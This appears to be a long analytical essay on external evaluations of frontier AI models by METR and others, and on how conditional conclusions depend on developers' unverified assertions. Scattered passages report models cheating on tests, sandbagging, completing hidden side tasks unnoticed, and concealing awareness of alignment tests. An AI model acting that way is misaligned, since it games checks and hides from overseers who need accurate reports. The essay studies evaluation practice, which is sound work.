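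The label tells readers that METR had a doubt and that Anthropic's answer resolved it, but readers can't always judge whether the answer was good enough. For example, METR objected that Anthropic could have examined whether its agents reason openly about cheating when they face impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that they generally do, and METR published the reply, so anyone who later obtains the transcripts could check it. METR also wanted more analysis of why Opus 4.6 was less prone than earlier models to refuse AI safety research. METR dropped this objection after Anthropic explained the cause, but did not publish the explanation.

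Other answers only made an objection less serious. Anthropic had run an automated scan of its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns scores during training, to estimate how far they rewarded seeking power. METR at first considered the lack of information about this scan a significant issue, but downgraded it to a minor one after Anthropic described the results, further scans and some human checking. Anthropic also disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments, and said that a basic human review had found nothing to suggest that these were more worrying than the rest. METR said this review substantially reduced its uncertainty. METR changed its rating on the basis of Anthropic's own assertions, and told readers so.

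Private information could also weaken a developer's argument. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous misaligned goals because it was similar enough to Opus 4.5. METR considered its own measurements and what Anthropic had told it about changes in scale and training, and thought the changes might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong reassurance about Opus 4.6.

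Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to do so. In another disclosure, it then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and, sensibly, slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

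METR judged Anthropic's five redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's substantive disagreements. METR thought that revealing the passages would harm Anthropic's interests without improving public understanding much, although Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little harm. METR did not apply these criteria to information that Anthropic had shared only in correspondence. If a developer left important evidence out of its report altogether, METR's review of the redactions would therefore not cover it.

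### Agreeing with a conclusion but not its evidence

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of its tests of autonomous ability had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this".

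The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. METR also thought that the survey's title and wording might encourage employees to understate the model's abilities. Its earlier research on programmers had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their own work.

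Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR repeated the substance of this claim in its March review, writing that all five had changed their answers. During the later review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR concluded in its original May review that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing response as a negative one. METR moved this point to an appendix in an updated version, written in anticipation of a correction by Anthropic.

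The episode shows what an evaluator can learn by questioning a developer without direct access to its records. METR corrected a statement it had previously accepted, but the correction also came from Anthropic. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five employees, but noted that it "only received summaries" of the conversations. It also found the risk report's account of the survey and of internal monitoring generally consistent with what Anthropic had told it privately. Because Anthropic supplied both accounts, their agreement is weak corroboration.

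METR based its agreement substantially on its own tests of Opus 4.6, and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research during months of public use, rather than making it conditional on the survey being sound. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Readers get METR's overall judgment and can see that most of the support comes from outside the company. An evaluator can't rely on evidence from public use before a model's release, when nobody outside the company has used it for long.

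METR's ratings also show a weak step in the argument. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research, but was uncertain whether this was enough to make the risk low. Progress might accelerate dramatically without full automation, for example if AI carried out all the experiments and engineering while humans still chose the direction. METR also said it had not deeply investigated whether AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

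### The reviews of October and November 2026

In the autumn, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. In the 20 October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained that they had used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". This notice partly serves as an assumption list, because readers can see from it that the reviewers examined Anthropic's argument without gathering separate evidence about its factual premises. However, readers cannot see from it which of those premises would change the conclusion if they were false.

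METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data for the 5 November review on automated research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR says it described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

Greater access let METR check more but made its own work harder for readers to verify. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the evidence for METR's accompanying assessment of research at Anthropic included benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's extensive redactions made it "harder for others to check METR's work", but still thought they were right, partly because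 the details were commercially sensitive. Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR found ambiguous.

### A review whose scope OpenAI set

METR's review of gpt-oss-120b, published in October 2025, was narrower than any of these. OpenAI planned to release the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone would be able to train it further. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the model adversarially to see whether a malicious user could make it reach the "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the method.

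OpenAI limited the scope to recommendations that concerned additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. The review also left out risks from an actor with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that retrained the model heavily and published the result.

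METR initially saw a draft paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts from OpenAI's experiments on o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI then experimented on a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and said it had adopted nine of the 17, but METR's own table adds up to eight. METR does not explain the difference, which may come from an urgent recommendation that it considered only partly addressed.

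That recommendation was for OpenAI to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the "High" level. OpenAI first described its decision as a "holistic process", and later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it registered them. Without seeing the thresholds, METR could not have determined whether the model stayed below them, even with a perfect test.

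METR reported this gap clearly and did not offer a conclusion about overall risk, not even a conditional one. By its own count, OpenAI adopted nine recommendations, so it did change parts of its method in response to outside advice, but that advice had to fit the time and subjects OpenAI had chosen. The count does not measure safety, though a reader could mistake it for a measure of safety.

### Control over the published text

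OpenAI also had to approve the gpt-oss review before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the company's published paper and an earlier draft. The reference concerned OpenAI's response to the recommendation about thresholds, so it might have helped readers judge that response. METR disclosed the removal in a footnote and said that its conclusions had not changed.

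Anthropic could veto the reviews of March, May and 20 October 2026. It made no redactions to the last two. In March, METR reworded the point about changes between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to reveal less about them, and said that the missing information was not important to its major conclusions. A developer can benefit from a veto it never uses, because an evaluator may soften a report to avoid it. However, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the March and May reviews that they were under way, so outsiders could have noticed if either had never appeared.

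METR's terms have since become less restrictive. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR publish independent assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that carries out narrower checks, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

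OpenAI's terms were stricter for the pilot test of its monitoring system in the summer of 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose redactions, but did say they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

The table compares METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its reviews. AISI has no row because its one-line summaries do not answer most of these questions.

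| METR's work | Are premises listed? | Is their source named? | Is their checking status stated? | Is the conclusion conditional? | May the developer review the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, November 2025 | Yes, beside OpenAI's assertions | Yes | Yes, as not independently verified | Yes | OpenAI saw a preliminary report |
| METR on gpt-oss, October 2025 | No | Yes, for OpenAI's statements | In part; METR names what OpenAI withheld | No conclusion about overall risk | Yes, with a right of approval |
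| METR on sabotage risk, March 2026 | Yes, as Anthropic's claims | Yes, including private answers | In part; METR marks private answers but does not grade their verification | No; public use of the model adds support | Yes, with a veto |
| METR on automated research, May 2026 | Yes, as five claims METR selected | Yes | In part; METR notes where it saw only summaries | No; outside evidence supports it | Yes, with a veto |
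| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, 20 October 2026 | Yes, in Anthropic's report | Yes, Anthropic's report alone | Only through a general notice on access | In effect, on the report being accurate | Yes, with a veto |
| METR on automated research, 5 November 2026 | A companion table lists evidence instead | Yes, Anthropic's internal data | In part; METR describes important redactions | Not in METR's summary | Yes, for redactions that METR may disclose |

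## How much does a conditional conclusion tell someone who has to decide?

Someone who has to act on an evaluation needs to know how likely its conclusion is to be true. A conditional conclusion gives that probability only for the case in which every premise is true. Suppose an official will permit the release of the invented model that solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks only if there is at least a 90% chance that the model cannot break into a defended network unaided. The evaluator tells her that this is 98% likely if eight premises are true. She can't compare the 98% with her 90% threshold until she has considered what happens if a premise is false.

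### From the evaluator's figure to the reader's

Let C be the conclusion, and let A mean that all the premises are true. The official needs P(C), the overall probability of the conclusion:

P(C) = P(C|A) × P(A) + P(C|not A) × P(not A)

P(C|A), the evaluator's 98%, is the chance that the conclusion is true if every premise holds. P(A) is the chance that every premise holds, and P(not A) is the chance that at least one is false. P(C|not A) is the chance that the conclusion is true if at least one premise is false. For example, the conclusion could still be true if the developer kept back a tool that would have made little difference to the score.

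Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied this formula to scientific reports about catastrophes. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens if it is. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. They thought the correction mattered little for more ordinary risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%, but this assumes that serious flaws are about as rare as in their example. Premises about a company's private conduct are much less certain, so the correction can be large for ordinary probabilities too.

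Suppose the official thinks each of the eight premises is 95% likely. If they are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that another fails, the chance that all eight hold is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%. At least one premise therefore has about a one in three chance of being false, although each looks fairly safe by itself. If C would still be true half the time in that case, P(C) is 0.98 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.34, or about 82%, and the official should refuse.

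Even if the official doesn't know whether the premises are independent, she can still set limits on P(A), the probability that all eight hold. It is lowest, at 60%, if no two premises ever fail together, because the eight 5% chances of failure then add up to 40%. It is highest, at 95%, if the premises all fail together or not at all.

| How the premises fail | Chance that all eight hold | Chance of C, if C is true half the time when a premise fails | Chance of C, if nothing is known about that case |
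|---|---|---|---|
| Never two together | 60% | 79% | 59% to 99% |
| Independently | 66% | 82% | 65% to 99% |
| All together | 95% | 96% | 93% to 98% |

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which sets rules for American intelligence agencies, matches words to ranges of probability. It classes 79% as "likely", 82% as "very likely" and 96% as "almost certain". The official could reach any of these three verdicts from the same list, with the same confidence in each item.

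Even the evaluator's 98% may be too high. Ord and colleagues defined A to mean that the whole argument is sound, including its theory, model and calculations. An assumption list contains only the premises the evaluator thought of, so a mistake elsewhere in the argument could still make the conclusion wrong.

### Premises that share a source

Many of the premises on a list may come from one company, and sometimes from one questionnaire. Suppose one employee answered eight questions, with a 90% chance that all the answers are true and a 10% chance that the employee was guessing, which gave each answer an even chance of being right. Each answer is then 95% likely to be true, and the chance that all eight are true is about 90%. It would be about 66% if the errors were independent, but here they are concentrated in the cases where the employee guessed.

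If C still holds half the time when a premise fails, P(C) rises to 93%, and the official can permit the release. But C is now less likely to hold in such cases, because more premises are likely to be false at once. When independent premises fail, usually only one is false, whereas an employee who guesses gets about four of the eight wrong. If C held in only a tenth of these cases, P(C) would be 89%, just below her threshold.

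When premises share a source, finding one false premise can also make the others less likely to be true. If the premises are independent, each of the others is still 95% likely to be true. In the questionnaire example, one false answer proves that the employee was guessing, so the chance that any other answer is true falls to 50%.

Premises can fail together even when the employee is careful and honest. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The argument needed separate claims about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting down the model. Barrett and colleagues pointed out that all three activities might depend on the same staff and budget, so a shortage of either could make several claims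 false at once.

For the same reason, evidence from outside the developer is especially useful. Ord and colleagues observe that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are flawed. For example, a mistake in Anthropic's staff survey could not have affected the evidence METR drew from public use of Claude Opus 4.6.

### What would the evaluator conclude if a premise were false?

The official who has to decide can find P(C|A), the probability of the conclusion if the assumptions hold, in the evaluator's report. She can roughly estimate P(A), the probability that the assumptions hold, from the company's past conduct, although the evaluator can probably estimate it better. She is least able to estimate P(C|not A), the probability of the conclusion if the assumptions don't all hold, because that depends on details of the tests and on how much an error in one premise would affect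 the rest of the argument.

P(C|not A) is also the term that matters most in the worked example. If the premises are independent and the official knows nothing about P(C|not A), P(C) could be anywhere from 65% to 99%, a range of 34 percentage points. If she knows that C is true in half of the cases where A is false, but not how the premises are related, the range is 17 points. Further testing that raised P(C|A) from 98% to 99% would add less than one point to P(C).

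A single figure for P(C|not A) would help, but a separate estimate for each premise would help more. Suppose C is 98% likely if all the premises hold, 90% likely if the developer withheld a minor tool, and only 10% likely if it trained the model to fail hacking tasks. Doubt about a premise lowers P(C) by the chance that the premise is false multiplied by the resulting fall in the probability of C. A 5% chance that the developer withheld the tool therefore lowers P(C) by 0.4 percentage points, while a 5% chance that it trained the model to fail lowers P(C) by 4.4. An assumption list that gives both premises the same prominence doesn't show this difference.

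METR's recalculations for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max show how faulty tasks and cheating affected the result, but METR did not state what it would conclude if one of OpenAI's assertions were false. Rough answers would have been enough, such as "we would no longer regard the risk as low" or "our conclusion would not change".

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) already tells American intelligence analysts to "explain the implications for judgments if assumptions prove to be incorrect". In its guidance, Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) asks analysts only to understand those implications, so an analyst could comply without explaining them to the reader.

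### Premises that already contain the conclusion

An evaluator can raise P(C|A) by assuming more. Suppose the evaluator adds a ninth premise, that nobody could get better results from the model than the evaluator did. If C is certain when all nine premises hold, the reported figure rises from 98% to 100%. If the official thinks the new premise is 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that every premise holds falls from 66% to 53%. P(C) is still 82%, because nobody has learned anything about the model.

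In the extreme case, the premises already contain the conclusion. An evaluator could truthfully write, "If the model lacks the abilities needed to break into a defended network, it cannot break into one." P(C|A), the probability of the conclusion given the assumptions, is 100%, but the official learns nothing about the model because the statement is true of every model, including the most dangerous.

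A broad premise can come close to assuming that the result is right, though evaluators are unlikely to assume this openly. For example, METR's first key assumption about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included the premise that nothing in the model's training made the results misleading. This premise defines the errors it rules out by their effect on the result, so nobody can fully check it without already knowing whether the result is right. The assertion that OpenAI did not suppress relevant capabilities is more useful because it describes something that OpenAI either did or did not do.

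METR's conclusion about GPT-5 was partly circular in a similar way. METR later wrote that forecasts should ideally be defined by inputs, such as calendar time or increases in computing power. An outsider can confirm that six months have passed, or perhaps that a company has doubled its computing power, without first deciding whether the company's models have become dangerous.

A conditional conclusion is informative when it takes work to get from the premises to the conclusion. A reader who accepted all of OpenAI's assertions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would still have needed METR's tests and reasoning to learn the model's time horizon and what METR's projection implied for the following six months.

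### Assumptions and defeaters in safety cases

Safety cases also contain premises that nobody has proved. Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) uses rectangles for claims, circles for references to evidence, and ovals marked with an A for assumptions. It defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement".

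Whoever draws the diagram attaches each assumption to the claim or step that needs it. For instance, an engineer who argues that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated each of its hazards would attach the assumption that all credible hazards have been identified. The engineer then asserts the claim only for circumstances in which the assumption is true, and the assumption applies to the whole argument supporting that claim. Readers can therefore see where an assumption enters the argument, whereas with METR's table they mostly have to work this out for themselves.

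The diagram does not show how likely an assumption is or what follows if it is false. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true. It also forbids a claim from supporting itself, even indirectly, but a check of the diagram's structure could miss a premise that repeats the conclusion in different words.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists, proposed a more demanding approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It requires people to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a report that the model has broken into a real network. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example because the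 model recognised the practice tasks as a test. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the inference from the evidence to the claim, for example because the model might be able to break in by a method that none of the 100 tasks covers.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) allows an argument to end in assumptions, but critics can challenge an assumption with a defeater, which someone must then investigate. If the defeater is right, the developer must change the argument or the system. Barrett and colleagues explain that the claim under attack, and every claim that depends on it, counts as unsupported until someone resolves the defeater or accepts it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision, but they do not expect engineers to remove every doubt.

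A conditional conclusion does not meet Bloomfield and Rushby's standard if one of its critical premises is unchecked, because listing the premise does not resolve a doubt that could change the conclusion. However, it would be unfair to expect every external evaluator of AI to meet this standard. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote mainly for conventional systems such as flight controls, which their developers are supposed to understand almost completely. Nobody understands a large AI model that well, and an outsider often can't see the records needed to resolve a doubt about its training.

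### Are the probabilities just guesses?

Nobody can measure the chance that a company answered a particular question correctly, so the 95% in the worked example is a guess, and the 82% depends on it. A precise-looking figure may give the official more confidence than she should have. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes how managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, although engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather. *Defeater Cards* (2026) says that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

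The arithmetic can also put candid evaluators at a disadvantage. Bloomfield and Rushby used to calculate confidence in a claim either by multiplying the probabilities of the claims beneath it or by adding up the doubts about them. For the eight premises, these methods give 66% and 60%. Both leave out the cases in which the conclusion is true although a premise is false. Barrett and colleagues applied them to the seven components of the seven-day argument and found that each component had to be about 99.3% likely for the overall claim to reach 95%. An evaluator who lists 16 premises at 95% each would get 44% by multiplication, but leaving out 12 of them would raise the result to 81%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, partly because separate claims sometimes reinforce one another.

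Evaluators could count doubts, or "defeaters", instead of estimating probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 5|8 means that people have resolved five of the eight defeaters they identified. But a trivial defeater counts as much as a fatal one. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording each defeater's severity and the reasons for including or dismissing it, which would partly correct this problem.

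The official still has to decide. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities whenever they can't avoid a choice. If she permits the release, she is treating P(C) as at least 90%, whether or not she writes the number down. Using words instead of a number would not remove the difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby note that people planning the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure.

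She can also use the bounds on P(A) without knowing how the premises are related, though the bounds do depend on how likely each premise is. If each were only 90% likely, the lower bound would fall from 60% to 20%, which is too low to help much.

The ranking of the premises by importance is often more reliable than the probability estimates. In the earlier example, a false answer about training reduces the chance of C by 88 percentage points, and a false answer about the minor tool reduces it by 8. Training is therefore the more important premise to check unless the answer about the tool is at least 11 times as likely to be false as the answer about training. An official who can't tell whether the chance of either answer being false is 3% or 10% can still be sure that training is the one to investigate first.

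Rankings are less secure when the premises are close. Barrett and colleagues illustrated the multiplication method with invented probabilities for the seven-day argument, which gave an overall confidence of 17%. Resolving a doubt about detecting attacks raised this to 25%, while resolving one about taking the model offline raised it to 20%. The 25% figure depends on confidence in one piece of evidence rising from 60% to 85%. If it rose only to 65%, resolving the doubt about taking the model offline would help more. Barrett and colleagues also recommend considering how much effort each investigation would take. When two premises are this close, it makes sense to start with the one that is easier to check.

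## Do readers see the conditions, or does the list hide how little was checked?

An evaluator's list of premises helps only the people who see it. Most people learn about an evaluation from the developer or the press, so they see its conditions only if those sources repeat them. One can trace the conditions of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 evaluations from the original reports to the developers' documents and then to news stories. At each step, readers need to know that the conclusion relies on statements from the developer that the evaluator did not verify.

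### Where METR put its warning

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max opens with a two-paragraph summary. In the first paragraph, METR states its conclusion and the condition that past trends continue. In the second, it adds that the assessment is also based on "assertions shared by OpenAI" and refers readers to a table. METR does not say until the note beneath that table, after the description of its methods, that it assumed these assertions were true and did not verify them.

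Someone who reads only the summary therefore learns that OpenAI supplied some of the premises, but not that METR took them on trust. The careful word "assertions" might make an attentive reader cautious. But in describing its methods, METR writes of OpenAI "confirming" that METR had missed no elicitation techniques, which could make the question seem settled.

The two conditions also differ in where they appear. "If trends hold" is part of the sentence that states the conclusion, so anyone who repeats that sentence in full repeats the condition. The condition about OpenAI's assertions is in a separate sentence on the basis of the assessment, which is easier to leave out.

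METR's best-known chart has a similar problem. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Readers could see the interval only by opening METR's web page and hovering over the point. METR's staff urged people on Twitter not to treat the latest results as definitive, but Lee thought that the chart, and this score especially, had done a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress.

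### How others retold the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report

OpenAI's announcement of the model referred readers to its system card for the results of outside evaluations. In the card, OpenAI kept the condition about trends, writing that the two dangers were unlikely within six months "absent a significant trend break". It gave the confidence interval and linked to METR's report. It also volunteered that METR might not have made full use of compaction, the feature that lets the model condense its earlier work and carry on. This was useful because it bears on whether METR had drawn out everything the model could do.

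In its card, OpenAI presents its own assertions as evidence for METR's conclusion, whereas METR had assumed that they were true and drawn the conclusion on that basis. The third of the card's three grounds for the conclusion is that "developer assurances and robustness checks support this picture". OpenAI adds that it "confirmed" that the results were in line with expectations and that METR "is not missing key information". The card's section on METR does not mention that METR had left the assertions unverified, or that OpenAI had to approve METR's report.

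OpenAI also dropped the limits on the assertions. It stated that METR is not missing key information, without qualifiers like the "directly", "core" and "drastically" in METR's table. It reported that METR did not think sandbagging had significantly affected the results, but left out METR's admission that its evidence against sandbagging was weak. A short summary has to leave things out, and OpenAI may not have intended to mislead anyone, but each of these changes makes the conclusion look better supported than it was.

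Other accounts kept the condition about trends but dropped the assertions. The newsletter post *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* reports that either danger would require a significant break in the trend. It adds the sensible caveat that six months is not a long time to be confident about, even for readers who fully trust METR's judgment. It does not mention that this judgment depends on OpenAI's assertions. PulseAugur's *METR finds GPT-5.1-Codex-Max poses low risk for AI R&D automation*, an AI-written summary, mentions possible breakthroughs and increases in computing power but not OpenAI's assertions.

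Smith, writing for Aigazine, told readers that another six months of similar progress would leave OpenAI's models below METR's thresholds for concern. He concluded that AI could handle longer tasks "without crossing into risky territory", although METR had examined only two routes to disaster. eWEEK's *OpenAI Makes Coding Leap With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max Launch* (2025) covers the model's speed, cost and cybersecurity risks but doesn't mention METR, so its readers saw neither METR's conclusion nor the conditions attached to it.

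### GPT-5.6 Sol

In its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR did not say whether it had verified OpenAI's benchmark scores or questionnaire answers, so others had less to pass on. It mentions the scores in the sentence giving its reasons for its conclusion about the model's abilities, but the answers only in a list of what OpenAI provided.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a paragraph on the evaluation, labeled as OpenAI's own summary. It says that METR considered "other evaluation results and incident-reporting shared by OpenAI" and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. The paragraph shows readers that OpenAI supplied evidence but does not mention the questionnaire answers or OpenAI's right to approve METR's post.

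The summary also changes METR's reasoning. OpenAI left out the long-term trend in AI capabilities, the part of the argument that did not come from OpenAI. It put the incident reports beside the benchmark scores, although METR had discussed the reports separately, as evidence of how well OpenAI could detect misalignment. It also added its own explanation, that the cheating might reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent.

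OpenAI does report other evaluators' caveats in the same card. It includes AISI's warning that its test networks were simpler and smaller than those of real companies. It also notes an ambiguity in Apollo Research's results. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it was undergoing an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, which could mean either that it noticed less often or that it more often noticed without saying so. These caveats concern the tests and the model, whereas most of those missing from the paragraph on METR concern OpenAI's own part in the evaluation.

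News accounts varied in whether they mentioned that METR relied on OpenAI's benchmark results. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) says that results "provided by OpenAI" led METR to its view of the model's abilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports METR's conclusion about automated research without mentioning that the conclusion relied on OpenAI's scores, though it does say that OpenAI shared findings from its internal monitoring.

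Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* omits METR's conclusion about automated research but examines the reassurance METR drew from OpenAI's incident reports. It contrasts this reassurance with Apollo Research's ambiguous result, and warns that a model that lies well may soon look the same as one with no catastrophic misalignment. Its readers learn less about METR's conclusion than The Decoder's readers do, but more about how much outsiders depend on OpenAI to report what it sees.

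| Account | METR's conclusion on risk | Is the reader told that METR used information from OpenAI? | Is the reader told that it was unverified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1-Codex-Max** | | | |
| METR, summary | Given, if trends hold | Yes | No |
| METR, note to the table | Not repeated there | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, system card | Given, if trends hold | Yes, as support for the result | No |
| *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* | Given, if trends hold | No | No |
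| PulseAugur | Given, if trends hold | No | No |
| Smith | Given, if progress is similar | No | No |
| eWEEK, 2025 | Not mentioned | No | No |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | | | |
| METR, post | Given | Yes | No; METR does not state whether it checked |
| OpenAI, system card | Given | Yes | No |
| eWEEK, 2026 | Only that the model is not far beyond its rivals | Yes, about benchmark scores | No |
| The Decoder | Given | Only about misbehaviour | No |
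| Transformer | Not mentioned | Only about misbehaviour | No |

None of the nine retellings mentions that the information was unverified. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this is hardly the journalists' fault, because METR had not told them. Nine retellings are too few to show how often such conditions are omitted, and the weakest of them probably have few readers.

### From a preliminary test to a thorough one

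Readers can miss the limits of an evaluation when they learn about it from a developer's announcement. METR described its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as preliminary and did not assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) correctly says that external evaluators including METR tested the model before release. But the next sentence is about Anthropic's own alignment tests, so a reader might suppose that METR tested alignment too.

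Business Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model* then discusses the outside testing under safety. It reports that Anthropic highlighted that the model was "tested thoroughly, including by outside evaluators like METR". The word "thoroughly" does not appear in Anthropic's sentence about METR and is nearly the opposite of METR's own description. Neither the announcement nor the news story reported METR's findings, so neither misstated them, but naming a respected evaluator was enough to suggest a favourable result.

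### Do caveats work when readers see them?

Researchers have tested the effect of caveats in health and science news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. They left one group of releases unchanged. For the others, they proposed headlines and claims that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, or both. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

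Such statements appeared in 15% of the news about releases for which the researchers had proposed them, and in 10% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Press officers had not always followed the proposals, and some had added cautious wording without being asked. When Adams and colleagues compared releases by their final wording, the statements appeared in 20% of the news about releases that contained them and 0% of the news about the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause, because the press officers had chosen which releases to change, but it still suggests that journalists very rarely add a caveat missing from the document they work from. Cautious releases received no less coverage than the others.

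For many readers, METR's summary and OpenAI's system card serve as a press release. Neither mentions that the assertions were unverified, so it is unsurprising that later accounts didn't either. The trial also suggests that moving the warning into the summary would help only somewhat, since most news stories omitted the caveat even when the press release included it.

Readers do notice caveats in what they read. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) reports four experiments in which participants judged stories with a caveat, such as a statement that further research was needed, to be more cautious than stories without one, and no less interesting. An evaluator therefore has little reason to fear that a prominent warning will drive readers away. But recognising that a report is cautious is easier than working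 out how much to lower one's confidence in it.

An experiment on financial conflicts of interest suggests that people find this second task hard. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate estimates. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were accurate, and others if they were high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about this second arrangement.

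Advisers who wanted high estimates suggested about $4 more on average when the estimators knew about their incentive. Disclosure made the advice worse, perhaps because the advisers expected a discount or felt that they had given fair warning. The estimators who knew did discount the advice more heavily, but not by enough. Their estimates were still more than $1 higher than those of the estimators who did not know, and they earned less.

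An evaluator might similarly feel freer to rely on a weak assertion once it has said that it did not check it. Nothing in METR's reports shows that this happened, and the comparison is loose. The advisers earned money by misleading the estimators, whereas METR takes no payment for evaluations, although it depends on developers for access. On the other hand, the estimators had at least seen the jars, while someone reading about OpenAI's training methods has no independent impression to compare with the company's statement.

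None of these experiments tested readers of AI evaluations. Officials and researchers who read such reports for a living may be better at noticing an unverified claim than students or the general public, but they must also consider many premises instead of one caveat.

### Can a list make an evaluation look more thorough than it was?

Most retellings omit the list of assumptions. A different complaint is that the list misleads the readers who do see it, because its format makes unchecked statements look like the results of an inspection.

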